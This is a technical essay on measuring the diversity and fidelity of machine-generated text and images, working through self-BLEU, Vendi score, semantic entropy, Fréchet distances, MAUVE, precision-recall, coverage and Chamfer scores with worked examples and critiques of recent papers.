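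Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores based on content are more reliable than scores based on form. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge which of two sets was more diverse. On GPT-4-turbo's sentences, the Chamfer score agreed with the judge 80.6% of the time and self-BLEU-3 only 48.4%. But most of the gap comes from the spoiled sets, where the figures were 80.8% and 27.6%. On well-formed sets they were 80.2% and 73.5%, and on well-formed sets from another model, Qwen2.5-14B, self-BLEU-3 agreed with the judge slightly more often than Chamfer did. Self-BLEU therefore seems to be a passable measure of variety in well-formed text but a very bad one in spoiled text. However, the researchers told the judge to take common sense into account, and they checked its judgments against human annotators only on well-formed sets.

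### Counting the ideas

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. The calculation starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of outputs, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely unlike ones. Dividing the table by the number of outputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. If the outputs fall into groups of identical items and the groups have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of outputs in one group. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

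Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ × ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 for four identical sentences and 4 for four completely different ones. It is 2 for two pairs of identical sentences and 1.75 for three copies of one sentence plus one other, so it doesn't have the Chamfer score's problem with identical pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an embedding-based version averaged 2.01 for the default sets, and 1.60 and 1.55 for the two sets that contained only two original sentences.

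The Vendi score is another measure of wording when the evaluator computes similarity from n-grams. When the evaluator uses embeddings, the score measures meaning but has the same faults as the embeddings, including the compressed range described in the previous section. If an encoder gives every pair of texts a similarity of 0.99, any four texts will have a Vendi score of about 1.05, however different their meanings are.

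A more direct method is to have a model sort outputs into groups by meaning. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, do this with semantic entropy. Their test problems include practical puzzles that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. At each step of a solution, the language model under test proposes ten possible next steps. A second model puts two proposals in the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a group, P(C), is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and

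semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Semantic entropy is 0 for ten rewordings of one idea and ln 5, or 1.61, for five equally probable ideas, however many ways the model words each of them. On 50 of the puzzles, three annotators judged which of two models produced the wider range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority with a Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for self-BLEU and 0.37 for Distinct-1. The average cosine similarity of embeddings, which is simpler to compute, reached 0.49. The test compared only three models, so the ranking of these metrics could easily change on other tasks.

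In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect false answers. If a model gives five different answers to a question that has only one right answer, those answers are probably guesses. Tan and colleagues treat the same spread of answers as a sign of creativity because the problems they use have many good solutions.

### How much variety is right

Broken systems often get the highest diversity scores. When Wang and colleagues fed their decoder random noise instead of brain recordings, it produced gibberish, and its opening entropy rose to 11.08 bits, far above the 6.35 bits of the human sentences. They therefore aim to match the human values of opening entropy and self-BLEU, and treat a large departure in either direction as a fault.

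In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early large language model, by several methods. Searching for the most probable continuation produced loops of repeated phrases, and drawing words from the model's full distribution produced incoherent text. They argued that the best method should produce text about as predictable as human text, and they also compared the self-BLEU of the generated text with that of human text.

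There is also a mathematical reason not to reward low self-BLEU without limit. Li and colleagues constructed artificial models that beat samples of real text on both BLEU and self-BLEU. Ranking systems by high BLEU and low self-BLEU would therefore place these models above a perfect imitation of human writing.

Matching the human value makes sense only if the evaluator computes both values from the same number of texts, of similar length, and over the same unit. That is easy across prompts, where each prompt has one human text and one output, but harder across samples for one prompt, because most datasets don't contain ten human answers to the same question. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a model standing in for human users should reproduce the full range of what people say. But a conversation normally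 has only one human reply at each point, so they have no human self-BLEU to compare with that of the eight replies they generated each time. They treat lower self-BLEU as better, which is reasonable only while the models are less varied than people. The evaluator must also decide whether to compare the model with many people or with one, since ten people will usually differ more than one person answering ten times.

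Matching the human value on a diversity measure is weak evidence on its own. A system could reach an opening entropy of 6.35 bits with openings that no human writer would use, and its self-BLEU could equal the human value even if its outputs left out whole topics.

Some users want more variety than any human corpus contains. Someone who asks for ways to rescue a failing business doesn't benefit if the model is as repetitive as the average business book. This is a good reason not to treat the diversity of human writing as a universal target, but it doesn't justify maximising diversity. Matching human diversity is the right target when the claim is that outputs resemble human writing. If the claim is that a system helps people find ideas, the relevant measure is how many different workable ideas it produces. Suppose one system's ten suggestions contain nine different ideas, two of them workable,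 and another's contain five, all workable. The second system is more useful, although every measure of variety would probably favour the first.

Tan and colleagues partly allow for this by having a group of language models judge whether each finished solution is feasible, safe and effective. But the finished solution contains only the most probable proposal from each step. The judges never see the other nine, which also count towards semantic entropy, so a model can still get credit for varied ideas that wouldn't work. It would be better to judge every proposal first and count the groups only among those that pass.

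## Distances between real and generated collections

To find out whether a system leaves out whole topics, an evaluator has to compare its outputs with real examples. To do this with a set-level distance, the evaluator turns every real and generated item into an embedding and measures how far apart the two collections of embeddings are.

### The Fréchet distance

The most widely used formula looks only at the mean and covariance of each collection. If the generated embeddings have mean m and covariance C, and the real ones have mean mᵣ and covariance Cᵣ, then

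d² = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(CCᵣ)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. It is large when the generated items differ from the real ones on average, for example when all the generated photographs are too dark. A covariance is a table whose diagonal holds the variance of each embedding coordinate and whose other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal. The second term is zero when the two covariances are equal and grows as the spread or the correlations differ.

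If the embeddings have only one coordinate, each table is a single variance, s² or sᵣ². The second term becomes s² + sᵣ² − 2ssᵣ, and the formula simplifies to

d² = (m − mᵣ)² + (s − sᵣ)²

Suppose the real embeddings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose embeddings have a mean of 7 and the same standard deviation scores (7 − 5)² = 4. A generator that always produces the same output, with an embedding of exactly 5, scores (0 − 2)² = 4. The formula therefore penalises the constant output no more than it penalises varied outputs with a mean that is off by 2.

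With more coordinates, correlations matter too. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 in both collections, but their correlation is 0.6 in the real data and −0.6 in the generated data. Comparing one coordinate at a time would reveal no difference, but d² is 0.8.

### From photographs to sentences

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced this score for images as the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. Its encoder is Inception-v3, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One of the network's last layers gives 2,048 numbers for each image. The paper compared the mean and covariance of these numbers for 50,000 generated images with those for the training images. In its tests, FID rose as real images were damaged more heavily with noise, blur or black rectangles.

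The paper used FID only for images. Two years later, *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) adapted it to text by replacing Inception with BERT, a language model that can turn a sentence into an embedding. On image captions, the resulting Fréchet BERT distance from real captions was 0.460 for other real captions, 1.971 for captions from an ordinary language model, and 3.574 for captions from RankGAN, a GAN for text. BLEU, with the whole test set as references, ranked RankGAN above the language model, 0.569 to 0.507. RankGAN's captions were also more repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.583 against 0.425, which BLEU doesn't penalise.

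Montahaei and colleagues also proposed MS-Jaccard, a set-level score that needs no encoder. It takes the frequency of each n-gram in the two collections and divides the sum of the smaller frequencies by the sum of the larger ones. With n-grams up to length 4, the language model scored higher than RankGAN (0.322 against 0.224), so the Fréchet result was not just an artifact of using BERT.

*Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied the distance to chatbots, embedding each message together with its reply. If the encoder represents whether a reply fits its message, the score can detect replies paired with the wrong messages, which set-level scores normally miss.

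Fréchet distances from different papers are hard to compare because the formula varies. FID is the squared distance, Montahaei and colleagues take the square root, and the formula that Xiang and colleagues print doesn't square the distance between the means. For one coordinate whose means differ by 3 and standard deviations by 4, the three versions give 25, 5 and 19.

### How the encoder changes the result

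A distance between embeddings can only reflect differences that the encoder represents. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (November 2026) scored a large group of image generators with both Inception and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. With Inception, RAR-XL scored better than DiT-XL/2, with a Fréchet distance of 1.19 against 1.92 (lower is better). With DINOv2, it scored far worse, at 263 against 109.

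An encoder trained on photographs may also be a poor choice for other material. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that such encoders often behave unexpectedly on data unlike natural images. They got more sensible results for handwritten digits and pictures of sound frequencies from an untrained network with random weights.

For text, Xiang and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar language model. On one set of dialogues, the distance's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.40 with BERT and 1.00 with RoBERTa. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, however, was lower with RoBERTa (0.86) than with BERT (0.92), so the difference in rank correlation may come from a few systems with nearly equal scores. Each corpus also had only 60 to 150 samples from which to estimate the roughly 295,000 separate entries in the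 covariance of BERT's 768 coordinates.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software libraries resize images differently before encoding and that these choices can lead to vastly different FID scores.

### How the number of samples changes the result

Two samples of the same real data rarely have a Fréchet distance of zero, because their means and covariances differ by chance. When N numbers with standard deviation s are used to estimate a mean, the average squared error is s²/N. Squared errors can't cancel out, so chance usually makes the distance too high, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

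Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, write this as

FID from N images ≈ true FID + K/N

where K differs from one generator to another. Using the same number of images for every generator therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 3.0 and a K of 50,000, and B has a true FID of 3.5 and a K of 20,000. With 10,000 images each, A scores 8.0 and B scores 5.5. With 100,000, A scores 3.5 and B scores 3.7. Chong and Forsyth saw this kind of reversal between two GANs of identical design that they had trained separately. Their remedy is to compute FID at 15 sample sizes, plot it against 1/N, and extend the line to the point where 1/N is zero.

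Vashist and colleagues measured FID between subsets of real ImageNet photographs and the full training set of 1.2 million images. Subsets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images scored 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85. They conclude that a low FID isn't sufficient evidence that a model has learned the full distribution, because it only requires matching the mean and covariance, which a small subset of real images already does.

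The conclusion is right, but these scores mostly reflect sample size. Multiplying each score by its number of images gives 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500. These products are nearly constant, as the formula predicts if the true distance is zero and K is about 41,000. The subsets are random samples of the full collection, so a perfect generator would get about the same scores.

By the same arithmetic, a sample of 100,000 real images should have an FID of about 0.4. Vashist and colleagues used 100,000 images from each generator, and two generators trained to reduce their own Fréchet distance on Inception embeddings scored 0.39. FID therefore can't distinguish their output from real photographs, but other scores can. This training cut JiT-H's FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but raised its DINOv2 distance from 80 to 124. It improved both scores for the other generator, pMF-H.

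### What the mean and covariance leave out

The 2017 paper used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons" and assumed that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, which in one dimension is a bell curve. A mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely, so two Gaussians at a Fréchet distance of zero are identical. Other distributions can have a distance of zero and still differ greatly. In one dimension, a generator that produced only −1 and 1, equally often, would be at zero distance from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In 2,048 dimensions, a generator that can place points freely can match any mean and covariance with 2,049 different points.

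Vashist and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon. The generated set has six points: the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees, and its centre. The sets look different and have no point in common, but their means and covariances are equal, so their Fréchet distance is 0. (The exact zero depends on the usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of points. Dividing by the number of points gives about 0.0004.)

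Xiang and colleagues tested whether real embeddings are close to Gaussian by running a normality test on each coordinate. On a scale where 1 indicates a Gaussian, the averages were somewhat higher for RoBERTa (0.68 to 0.73) than for BERT (0.57 to 0.67). They suggest this is why RoBERTa did better in their study. The evidence is weak, because the results varied widely between coordinates, and coordinates can each look Gaussian when their joint distribution is not.

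These examples are possible but not typical. In an appendix, Vashist and colleagues removed classes from a set of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs. FID rose from 0.76 with all 1,000 classes to 7.80 with 500 and 35.46 with 100. Losing that much variety changes the mean and covariance, so FID detects it easily. The blind spot matters more when good generators differ only slightly, or when a generator has been trained to lower its FID.

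### Kernel distances and MAUVE

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the average similarity between real items, plus the average similarity between generated items, minus twice the average similarity between a real and a generated item. If these averages are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25, the squared MMD is 0.30. Repetitive output raises the second average and therefore the distance.

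*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) applied this to Inception embeddings and called the result the kernel Inception distance, or KID. Its main advantage is an unbiased estimator, so scores from small samples are right on average. The paper shows that FID has no such estimator. Even 10,000 real photographs from the CIFAR collection had an FID of about 8.1. KID scores vary more from sample to sample than FID scores, which Chong and Forsyth think is why few researchers adopted KID.

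KID doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but the differences it can detect depend on its kernel. The usual kernel is a cubic polynomial, which compares means, covariances and third-order moments such as skewness. The two pentagons are symmetrical enough that their third-order moments are zero, so KID with this kernel would hardly separate them either. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

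MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced for text in 2021, sorts the embeddings of human and machine texts into clusters and compares how much of each collection falls into each cluster. It penalises both machine text of a kind people rarely write and human text that the machine fails to imitate, and combines the two penalties into one score. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, used a reference collection of news about world affairs and sport. A collection with only world affairs and a collection that added business and science to the reference topics had almost the same MAUVE score, so someone trying to improve a generator could not tell from the score which of the two faults it had.

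### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Fidelity (how close generated items lie to some real item) and coverage (how much of the real variety they reach) need separate scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed the most common pair in 2019, with precision measuring fidelity and recall measuring coverage. The evaluator draws a ball around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated items that fall inside at least one ball. For recall, the evaluator draws the balls around the generated items instead, and the score is the share of real items that fall inside at least one. These scores are unrelated to the precision and recall of words.

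Le Bronnec and colleagues applied precision and recall to text, using GPT-2 embeddings, 4,000 texts on each side and k set to 4. The two scores distinguished the news collections that MAUVE could not, because leaving out sport lowers recall and adding business and science lowers precision.

Naeem and colleagues point out that one odd item can distort both scores. A real photograph unlike any other has distant neighbours and therefore a huge ball, and a generator can reach a precision of 1 by putting all its output inside. They propose two replacements, both with balls around real items only:

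density = (1/kM) × Σ (number of balls that contain generated item j)

coverage score = share of balls that contain at least one generated item

where M is the number of generated items. Density gives little credit for landing in one huge ball far from everything else. In an example by Naeem and colleagues, precision is 100% and density 60%. Odd generated items can't inflate the coverage score, because they have no balls of their own.

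These scores also have known expected values for a perfect generator, whose distribution is identical to the real one. Density averages 1. For coverage, if the samples are large and equal in size, each of a real item's nearest neighbours among all the other items is equally likely to be real or generated. The item's ball contains no generated items only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of 1/2^k. The expected coverage score is therefore 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.50 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5.

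Vashist and colleagues criticise the coverage score for depending heavily on k. For 10,000 images from the generator iMF-XL/2, coverage was 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 at three settings of k, almost exactly the values expected of a perfect generator. With Inception embeddings and this many images, the score doesn't separate the generator's output from real photographs, whatever k is.

Precision and recall have no such formula, so the evaluator has to score real data to learn what a good value is. With k = 1, subsets of real ImageNet photographs had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.49 to 0.52. The generator's precision of 0.52 is therefore as good as that of real photographs, and its recall of 0.44 is a little low, though both would look poor without this comparison.

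Most of these scores also fail on the pentagons. With k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all 1. The centre point lies inside all five balls and the other five points lie inside two each, so density is 15/6, or 2.5. Vashist and colleagues count the density result as another false indication that the sets are identical, but density would average 1 for identical distributions. With so few points, a density of 2.5 isn't strong evidence either way.

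### Rare is not the same as missing

Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a generator produces 99% cats and 1% dogs, all realistic. In principle, precision and recall are both 1, because every generated picture is of a real kind and every real kind occurs. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue for reporting a whole curve, whose two ends are the usual precision and recall. For two distributions P (real) and Q (generated) over a list of kinds, each point on the curve is

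precision = Σ min(λP, Q), recall = precision / λ

where λ runs from zero to infinity. At λ = 1, the cat generator has a precision and recall of min(0.5, 0.99) + min(0.5, 0.01) = 0.51. The middle of the curve reveals the imbalance that the ends conceal.

Vashist and colleagues ran a similar test with real photographs. They kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes but increased the share of images belonging to 100 of those classes from 10% to 90%. Recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74. FID, the older single-number measure, rose from 0.76 to 26.64, so it was far more useful than recall for detecting this imbalance.

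*CADMA* (2026) deals with the same problem by changing how the coverage score counts real items. If three real items lie close together and one generated item falls inside the balls around all three, the ordinary score counts all three as covered. CADMA pairs each generated item with at most one real item and finds the largest possible number of pairs. In this example, one real item is matched and the other two count as mode dropping, the paper's term for real items with too few generated ones nearby. A separate score counts surplus generated items in the same way. In a test that moved samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh, the matched score followed the true decline closely, while most older scores stayed too high.

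### Chamfer distances

Counting items inside balls discards information, since an item just inside the edge counts as much as one at the centre. Vashist and colleagues propose averaging the distances instead:

Chamfer fidelity = average distance from each generated item to the nearest real item

Chamfer coverage = average distance from each real item to the nearest generated item

For the pentagons, Chamfer fidelity is 0.72 and Chamfer coverage is 0.66. Lower is better for both. These measures differ from the Chamfer score in the previous section, which measured distances within one set of outputs, without real data.

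Two samples of the same data also have non-zero Chamfer distances, so these non-zero values do not by themselves support the conclusion of Vashist and colleagues that the metric detects the difference between the sets. In their test with subsets of real photographs, Chamfer fidelity stayed at about 10.6, while Chamfer coverage fell from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000. The researchers consider the fall desirable because a denser sample leaves smaller gaps. But a generator can then improve its coverage score by producing more images, so comparisons need equal numbers of images and a real sample of the same size as a baseline.

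In another experiment, they added increasing noise to encoded versions of 5,000 photographs and compared the resulting images with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 0.99 or above, while Chamfer fidelity worsened steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. This is an advantage of Chamfer fidelity, though the set-up favours it. Each image was a noisy copy of a photograph in the real set and probably stayed inside that photograph's ball. A generator's images aren't normally copies, so precision might do better on ordinary output.

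The table gives some of their results for trained generators. Lower numbers are better in every column. StyleGAN-XL is a GAN, and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. The other three generators need only one step.

| Generator | Fréchet, Inception (FID) | Fréchet, DINOv2 | Chamfer fidelity, DINOv2 | Chamfer coverage, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
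| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.0 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 108.6 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.1 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.7 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 54.1 |

Vashist and colleagues use comparisons like these to argue that small differences in FID no longer reliably indicate progress. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, and Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2. On both Chamfer distances, the first pair differs clearly and the second pair's ranking is clearly reversed. But the Chamfer columns use a different encoder from FID. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 gives the same picture of both pairs as the Chamfer distances, so most of the disagreement comes from changing the encoder, not the formula. Priming-L is better evidence for the Chamfer distances, because it scores better than DiT-XL/2 on both Fréchet distances and worse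 on both Chamfer distances. However, the gap in coverage is only 0.2, and the table can't show which formula is right.

### Splitting the cost of transport

In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (July 2026), Wang, Manole and colleagues proposed splitting one distance into a fidelity part and a diversity part. They start from optimal transport, which turns one collection into another by moving its items the smallest possible distance on average. That average distance is W₁. Every real item, or cluster of items, must receive its proper share of the moved items.

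A second cost, N, drops that last requirement and lets every evaluated item move to whichever real item is nearest. N therefore measures only how far the evaluated items lie from something real, and W₁ − N is the extra cost of getting the shares right. To make scores comparable, the method divides by κ, the average distance between two real items drawn at random:

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W₁ − N)/κ)

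fidelity × diversity = exp(−W₁/κ)

Both scores have a maximum of 1. The paper's "diversity" is a form of coverage, because the score compares the variety of the generated collection with that of a reference collection.

Suppose half the reference texts lie at position 0 on a line and half at position 10, so κ is 5.

| Evaluated texts | N | W₁ | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
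| All at 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 99% at 0, 1% at 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

When all the texts are at 1, half must move 1 and half must move 9, an average of 5. The last row is the cat generator again, and its diversity score is low here even though both kinds occur.

To test the scores on real text, Wang, Manole and colleagues made ten collections, five of academic papers and five of Wikipedia articles, with ten topics each. They used half the text on every topic as the reference and built ten subsets from the other half. The first subset contained one topic, and each later subset added another. Diversity should rise as topics are added, and fidelity should stay level because every topic is in the reference.

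Diversity rose significantly in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per topic. Fidelity changed significantly in two, but by only 0.002 and 0.005 per topic. In a separate test, the researchers replaced reference topics one at a time with unrelated ones, and fidelity fell by about 0.01 each time, so the measure is sensitive to unrelated topics.

The nested design makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so the ten points on each line aren't independent and the tests overstate the significance of the results. The subsets also grow as topics are added, so part of the rise in diversity could come from the extra text. On the five Wikipedia collections, nearest-neighbour precision and recall gave similar results, so this test doesn't show that the new scores are better.

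### Seven maths datasets

The second experiment tested whether the scores predict how useful a dataset is for training. Wang, Manole and colleagues started from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with about 7,400 for training. They made seven datasets by choosing between 0.1% and 10% of these problems as seeds and having a language model write variations on them. Each seed had 999 variations at 0.1% and nine at 10%, so the datasets were about the same size. The reference was another synthetic dataset, with one variation on every original problem. The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each dataset and tested it on unseen GSM8K problems.

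Diversity correlated with the model's accuracy (r = 0.973, p < 0.001). The correlation between fidelity and accuracy was −0.670 (p = 0.099), which isn't statistically significant.

With seven datasets, any correlation weaker than about 0.75 fails the usual test of significance. The first correlation passes, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1 by a standard approximation. The interval for fidelity runs from about −0.95 to 0.17. Because that range includes both a very strong negative relationship and none at all, we can't conclude from these data that fidelity is irrelevant.

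The design also made fidelity unlikely to affect the results, since the same language model wrote all the problems in the same way. If some datasets had been full of wrong answers or unrelated problems, fidelity might have predicted accuracy well.

The seven datasets also do not vary independently, because they form one series in which the number of seeds rises at each step and accuracy tends to rise with it. Any score that increases with the number of seeds would correlate strongly with accuracy, and Distinct-n might well be one. The experiment shows that the diversity score detects a difference the researchers created on purpose, and that this difference affected training in this case. To show that the score is a good guide to choosing training data, they would need datasets that differ in several ways at once, and a comparison with simpler measures on the same data.

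## How three scores can pick three different broken systems

Content recall, Distinct-1 and the Fréchet distance can each favour a different broken system, and four short sentences are enough to show it. This is a constructed example with four inputs, each with one reference:

1. the doctor treated the patient
2. the lawyer wrote the letter
3. the doctor wrote the book
4. the farmer sold the horse

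A shifted system answers each input with the reference for the next one, and the last input with the reference for the first. A constant system always answers "the doctor wrote the book". A random-word system outputs five content words each time, such as "carpet violin orbit mustard tunnel", that appear in neither the references nor its other outputs.

| System | Content recall | Distinct-1 | Squared Fréchet distance |
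|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1/12 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Constant | 5/12 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Random words | 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |

Among the broken systems, the constant one has the best recall, the random-word one has the highest Distinct-1, and the shifted one has the lowest Fréchet distance.

Each reference has three content words. The shifted system's only match is "wrote", on input 2, so its average recall is (0 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/12. The constant system matches "doctor" on input 1, "wrote" on input 2, all three words on input 3 and nothing on input 4, so its average recall is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5/12.

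Distinct-1 counts every word, including "the". Each system's outputs contain 20 words in total. The shifted system uses 11 different words, the constant system uses 4, and the random-word system uses 20.

To compute the Fréchet distance, we embed each text as a list of counts, one for each content word, and use population covariances, which divide by the number of texts. "Doctor" and "wrote" each occur in half the references, so each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The other eight words each have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The ten variances add up to 2.

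- The shifted system's outputs are the same four sentences in a different order, so the distance is 0.
- The constant system has a mean of 1 for "doctor", "wrote" and "book" and 0 for the other seven words. The squared distance between the means is 2 × 0.5² + 0.75² + 7 × 0.25² = 1.5. Its outputs have no variance, so the second term is the references' total variance, 2, and d² = 3.5.
- The random-word system adds 20 words with a mean of 0.25 each. The squared distance between the means is 2 × 0.5² + 8 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.25² = 2.25, and the new words' variances add up to 3.75. The two collections have no words in common, so the product of their covariances is zero and d² = 2.25 + 3.75 + 2 = 8.

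Recall does rank the perfect system first, whereas the Fréchet distance can't distinguish it from the shifted system and Distinct-1 ranks it below random words. But evaluators rarely have a perfect system, and without one, recall alone would lead them to choose the system that ignores its input.

### What each score leaves out

Each of the three scores can stay exactly the same when a change ruins the outputs, as long as the change doesn't affect anything in the score's formula. Content recall depends on which output is paired with which input, but it uses only the set of content words in each output and its reference. Distinct-n uses only the outputs, and the Fréchet distance uses only two means and two covariances.

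A system that swaps the nouns in a sentence, as in "The gunman killed police", can still have perfect recall. The outputs "The patient treated the doctor", "The letter wrote the lawyer", "The book wrote the doctor" and "The horse sold the farmer" have a recall of 1, a Distinct-1 of 0.55 and, with word counts as the embedding, a Fréchet distance of 0. The perfect system gets the same three scores, but none of these sentences has the right meaning.

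Replacing each different word in a text with its own made-up word throughout turns the text into gibberish but leaves Distinct-n unchanged for every n, because each different n-gram becomes exactly one new n-gram.

The Fréchet distance doesn't change when outputs move to the wrong inputs, as in the shifted system. It can also miss errors within the texts. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each real text reports both switches and the light, and the four possible reports are equally common. With 1 for "up" or "on" and 0 for "down" or "off", the real reports are (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). A generator that always gets the light wrong produces (0,0,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). In both collections, every number has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and every pair of numbers has covariance 0. The Fréchet distance is therefore 0, even though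 every generated report is false.

Trained encoders also discard information. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made damaged versions and harmless paraphrases of 500 passages. They expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above its average for two samples of undamaged human text. The Fréchet distance with BERT embeddings was 0.2 each for passages with added contradictions, passages with reversed causes, and paraphrases. Their own metric, which combines a kernel distance with embeddings from a much larger language model, gave 84, 26 and 6 respectively. The improvement came mainly from the embeddings. With the same embeddings, MAUVE's cluster comparison also detected all nine kinds of damage tested.

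### The shuffled-output control

Shuffling a system's outputs among the inputs, the check used for the cosine similarities of the Reddit answers, also shows whether a score depends on the inputs. In the four-sentence example, shuffling doesn't change Distinct-1 or the Fréchet distance for any system. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the perfect system's recall falls from 1 to 1/3, while the constant system's stays at 5/12.

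The shuffling control therefore tests systems as well as scores. A score that shuffling never changes is a set-level score. If shuffling lowers other systems' recall but not one particular system's, that system's recall is no evidence that it uses its inputs.

In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019), DeVries, Romero and colleagues ran a version of this control on 10,000 images of simple shapes. They swapped the inputs of 30% of the images, choosing pairs that differed in only one respect, such as horizontal position. The set of images stayed the same, so FID did too, no matter how far the shapes were from the positions their inputs specified.

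Trained systems can fail in similar ways. In *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021) compared two image generators on a task with photographs of faces. MUNIT, trained on unmatched inputs and outputs, had a better FID (37.0) than Pix2pix, trained on matched pairs (41.2). MUNIT's faces looked slightly better but had nothing to do with the inputs. In a test of turning shoe outlines into photographs, one version of a generator produced only black and red shoes. It had a lower squared error than the version with varied colours (153 against 167) but a far worse FID (31.6 against 9.9).

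The same generator can score well on one measure of diversity and badly on another. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built a text generator that needs no training and repeatedly lists the 400 most common words and word pieces of a web corpus. The entropy of the words within each text was 5.93, the highest in their test and above the 5.48 of real web text. But every text was identical, so self-BLEU was 1.000, the worst possible value.

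They also prove that, in unconditional generation, if a score averages marks given to each output separately, no system can beat one that always repeats the output with the highest mark. This applies to human marks too. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, point out that raters who see one sentence at a time won't penalise a model that produces only a few very good sentences.

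### A complete measure exists in theory

The four sentences show that these three scores can't replace one another, but they don't rule out that some other single score could be enough. For example, a measure that compares the full joint distributions of inputs and outputs can give a perfect score only to a model that produces each output as often as people would for the same input.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, describe such a measure as a guessing game. A judge sees an input and an output and guesses whether the output came from a person or the model, each being equally likely. The measure, L*, is twice the error rate of the best possible judge. If P(x, y) is the probability of an input x together with a human output y, and Q(x, y) is the same for the model, then

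L* = Σ min(P(x, y), Q(x, y))

L* is 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals 1 only if the distributions are identical. In the four-sentence example, if each reference is the only human answer, the perfect system scores 1 and the constant system, which is right on one input in four, scores 1/4. The shifted and random-word systems both score 0. So L* identifies the perfect system but gives correct sentences in the wrong places the same score as gibberish. It would also penalise a system for giving better answers than people do.

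In practice, nobody knows P, and long texts almost never repeat. Two samples of a thousand news articles from the same source may have no article in common, so counting shared texts would give a perfect model an L* of about 0. The variety of whole texts is just as hard to estimate. The simplest entropy estimate from 1,024 texts can't exceed 10 bits, even if the generator's true entropy is about 30 bits (a billion equally likely texts) or about 40 (a trillion).

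Training a classifier to judge the output doesn't solve the problem, because any real classifier makes at least as many errors as the best possible one. With enough test data, a low score shows that the model is poor, but a high score may only mean that the classifier is weak.

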